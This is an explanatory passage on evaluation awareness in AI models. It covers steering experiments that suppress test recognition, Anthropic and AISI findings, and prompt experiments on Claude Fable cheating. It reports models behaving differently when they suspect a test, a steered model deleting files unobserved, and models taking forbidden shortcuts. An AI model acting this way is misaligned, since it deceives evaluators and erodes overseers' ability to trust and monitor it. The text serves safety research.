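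- *Irrelevant contrasts.* For the two later models, the control vectors came from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They were built like the real vectors but had nothing to do with safety, and their effects were modest or not significant.
- *Unsteered variation.* The researchers ran an early version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each honeypot. Among replies that didn't mention a test, four of the features for fake or fictional content predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. So they probably matter a little without steering, but they explain only a small part of the differences between replies.

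None of these controls rules out that the vector might represent good conduct as well as recognition of a test. Anthropic considers this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because the sentence pairs it used don't mention good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule it out. One way to check would be to suppress the same vector in situations that the model already treats as real. If the model misbehaved more there too, suppressing the vector would be doing something other than hiding the test.

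One test of Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard it is to tell whether steering reveals behaviour a model was holding back. The model played an assistant that had been sharing a company's techniques with students, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files unobserved. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. With steering, it finished its routine work and deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. When models misbehave without steering in these tests, they usually include such reasoning. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action, or may have weakened its reasoning. In either case, the steering would have produced the deletion rather than revealed something the model had been holding back.

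If a model misbehaves more under steering, that is a reason to investigate, but not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use. If misconduct does not rise, the result is reassuring only if the steering clearly suppressed the model's internal recognition that it was being tested, as well as its remarks about tests. Even then, the model may have resisted the steering or recovered from it, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did when steered with distracting features.

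### The newest models

Evaluation awareness has become more common since Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The share of transcripts with such a score was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because it counts single turns and doesn't require a link to a choice.

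The figures come from the essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which argues that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one, because a model that recognises a test and decides to be careful would score 6 or more, and so would one that recognises a test and decides that the harm isn't real. In real use, the careful model would probably behave worse than it did in the test, and the other would probably behave better.

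A tester without access to activations can sometimes make a rough estimate by adding awareness through the prompt instead of removing it by steering. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, also from November, from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

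peralice calls the finding very tentative, and it comes from one line in one task. But it shows an effect of awareness without putting the activations into an unnatural state. It also gives a reason to doubt good scores elsewhere. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across the wider benchmark, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, and part of that lead may come from recognising the tests.

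Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The accompanying summary, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes the typical monitor as another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. Such a monitor can't see an agent's suspicion that it is being tested if the agent never writes it down. If models come to suspect a test in nearly every audit, testers will have almost no unsuspecting replies for comparison, and will need more realistic tests or steering that they have checked against a model whose behaviour in real use they already know.
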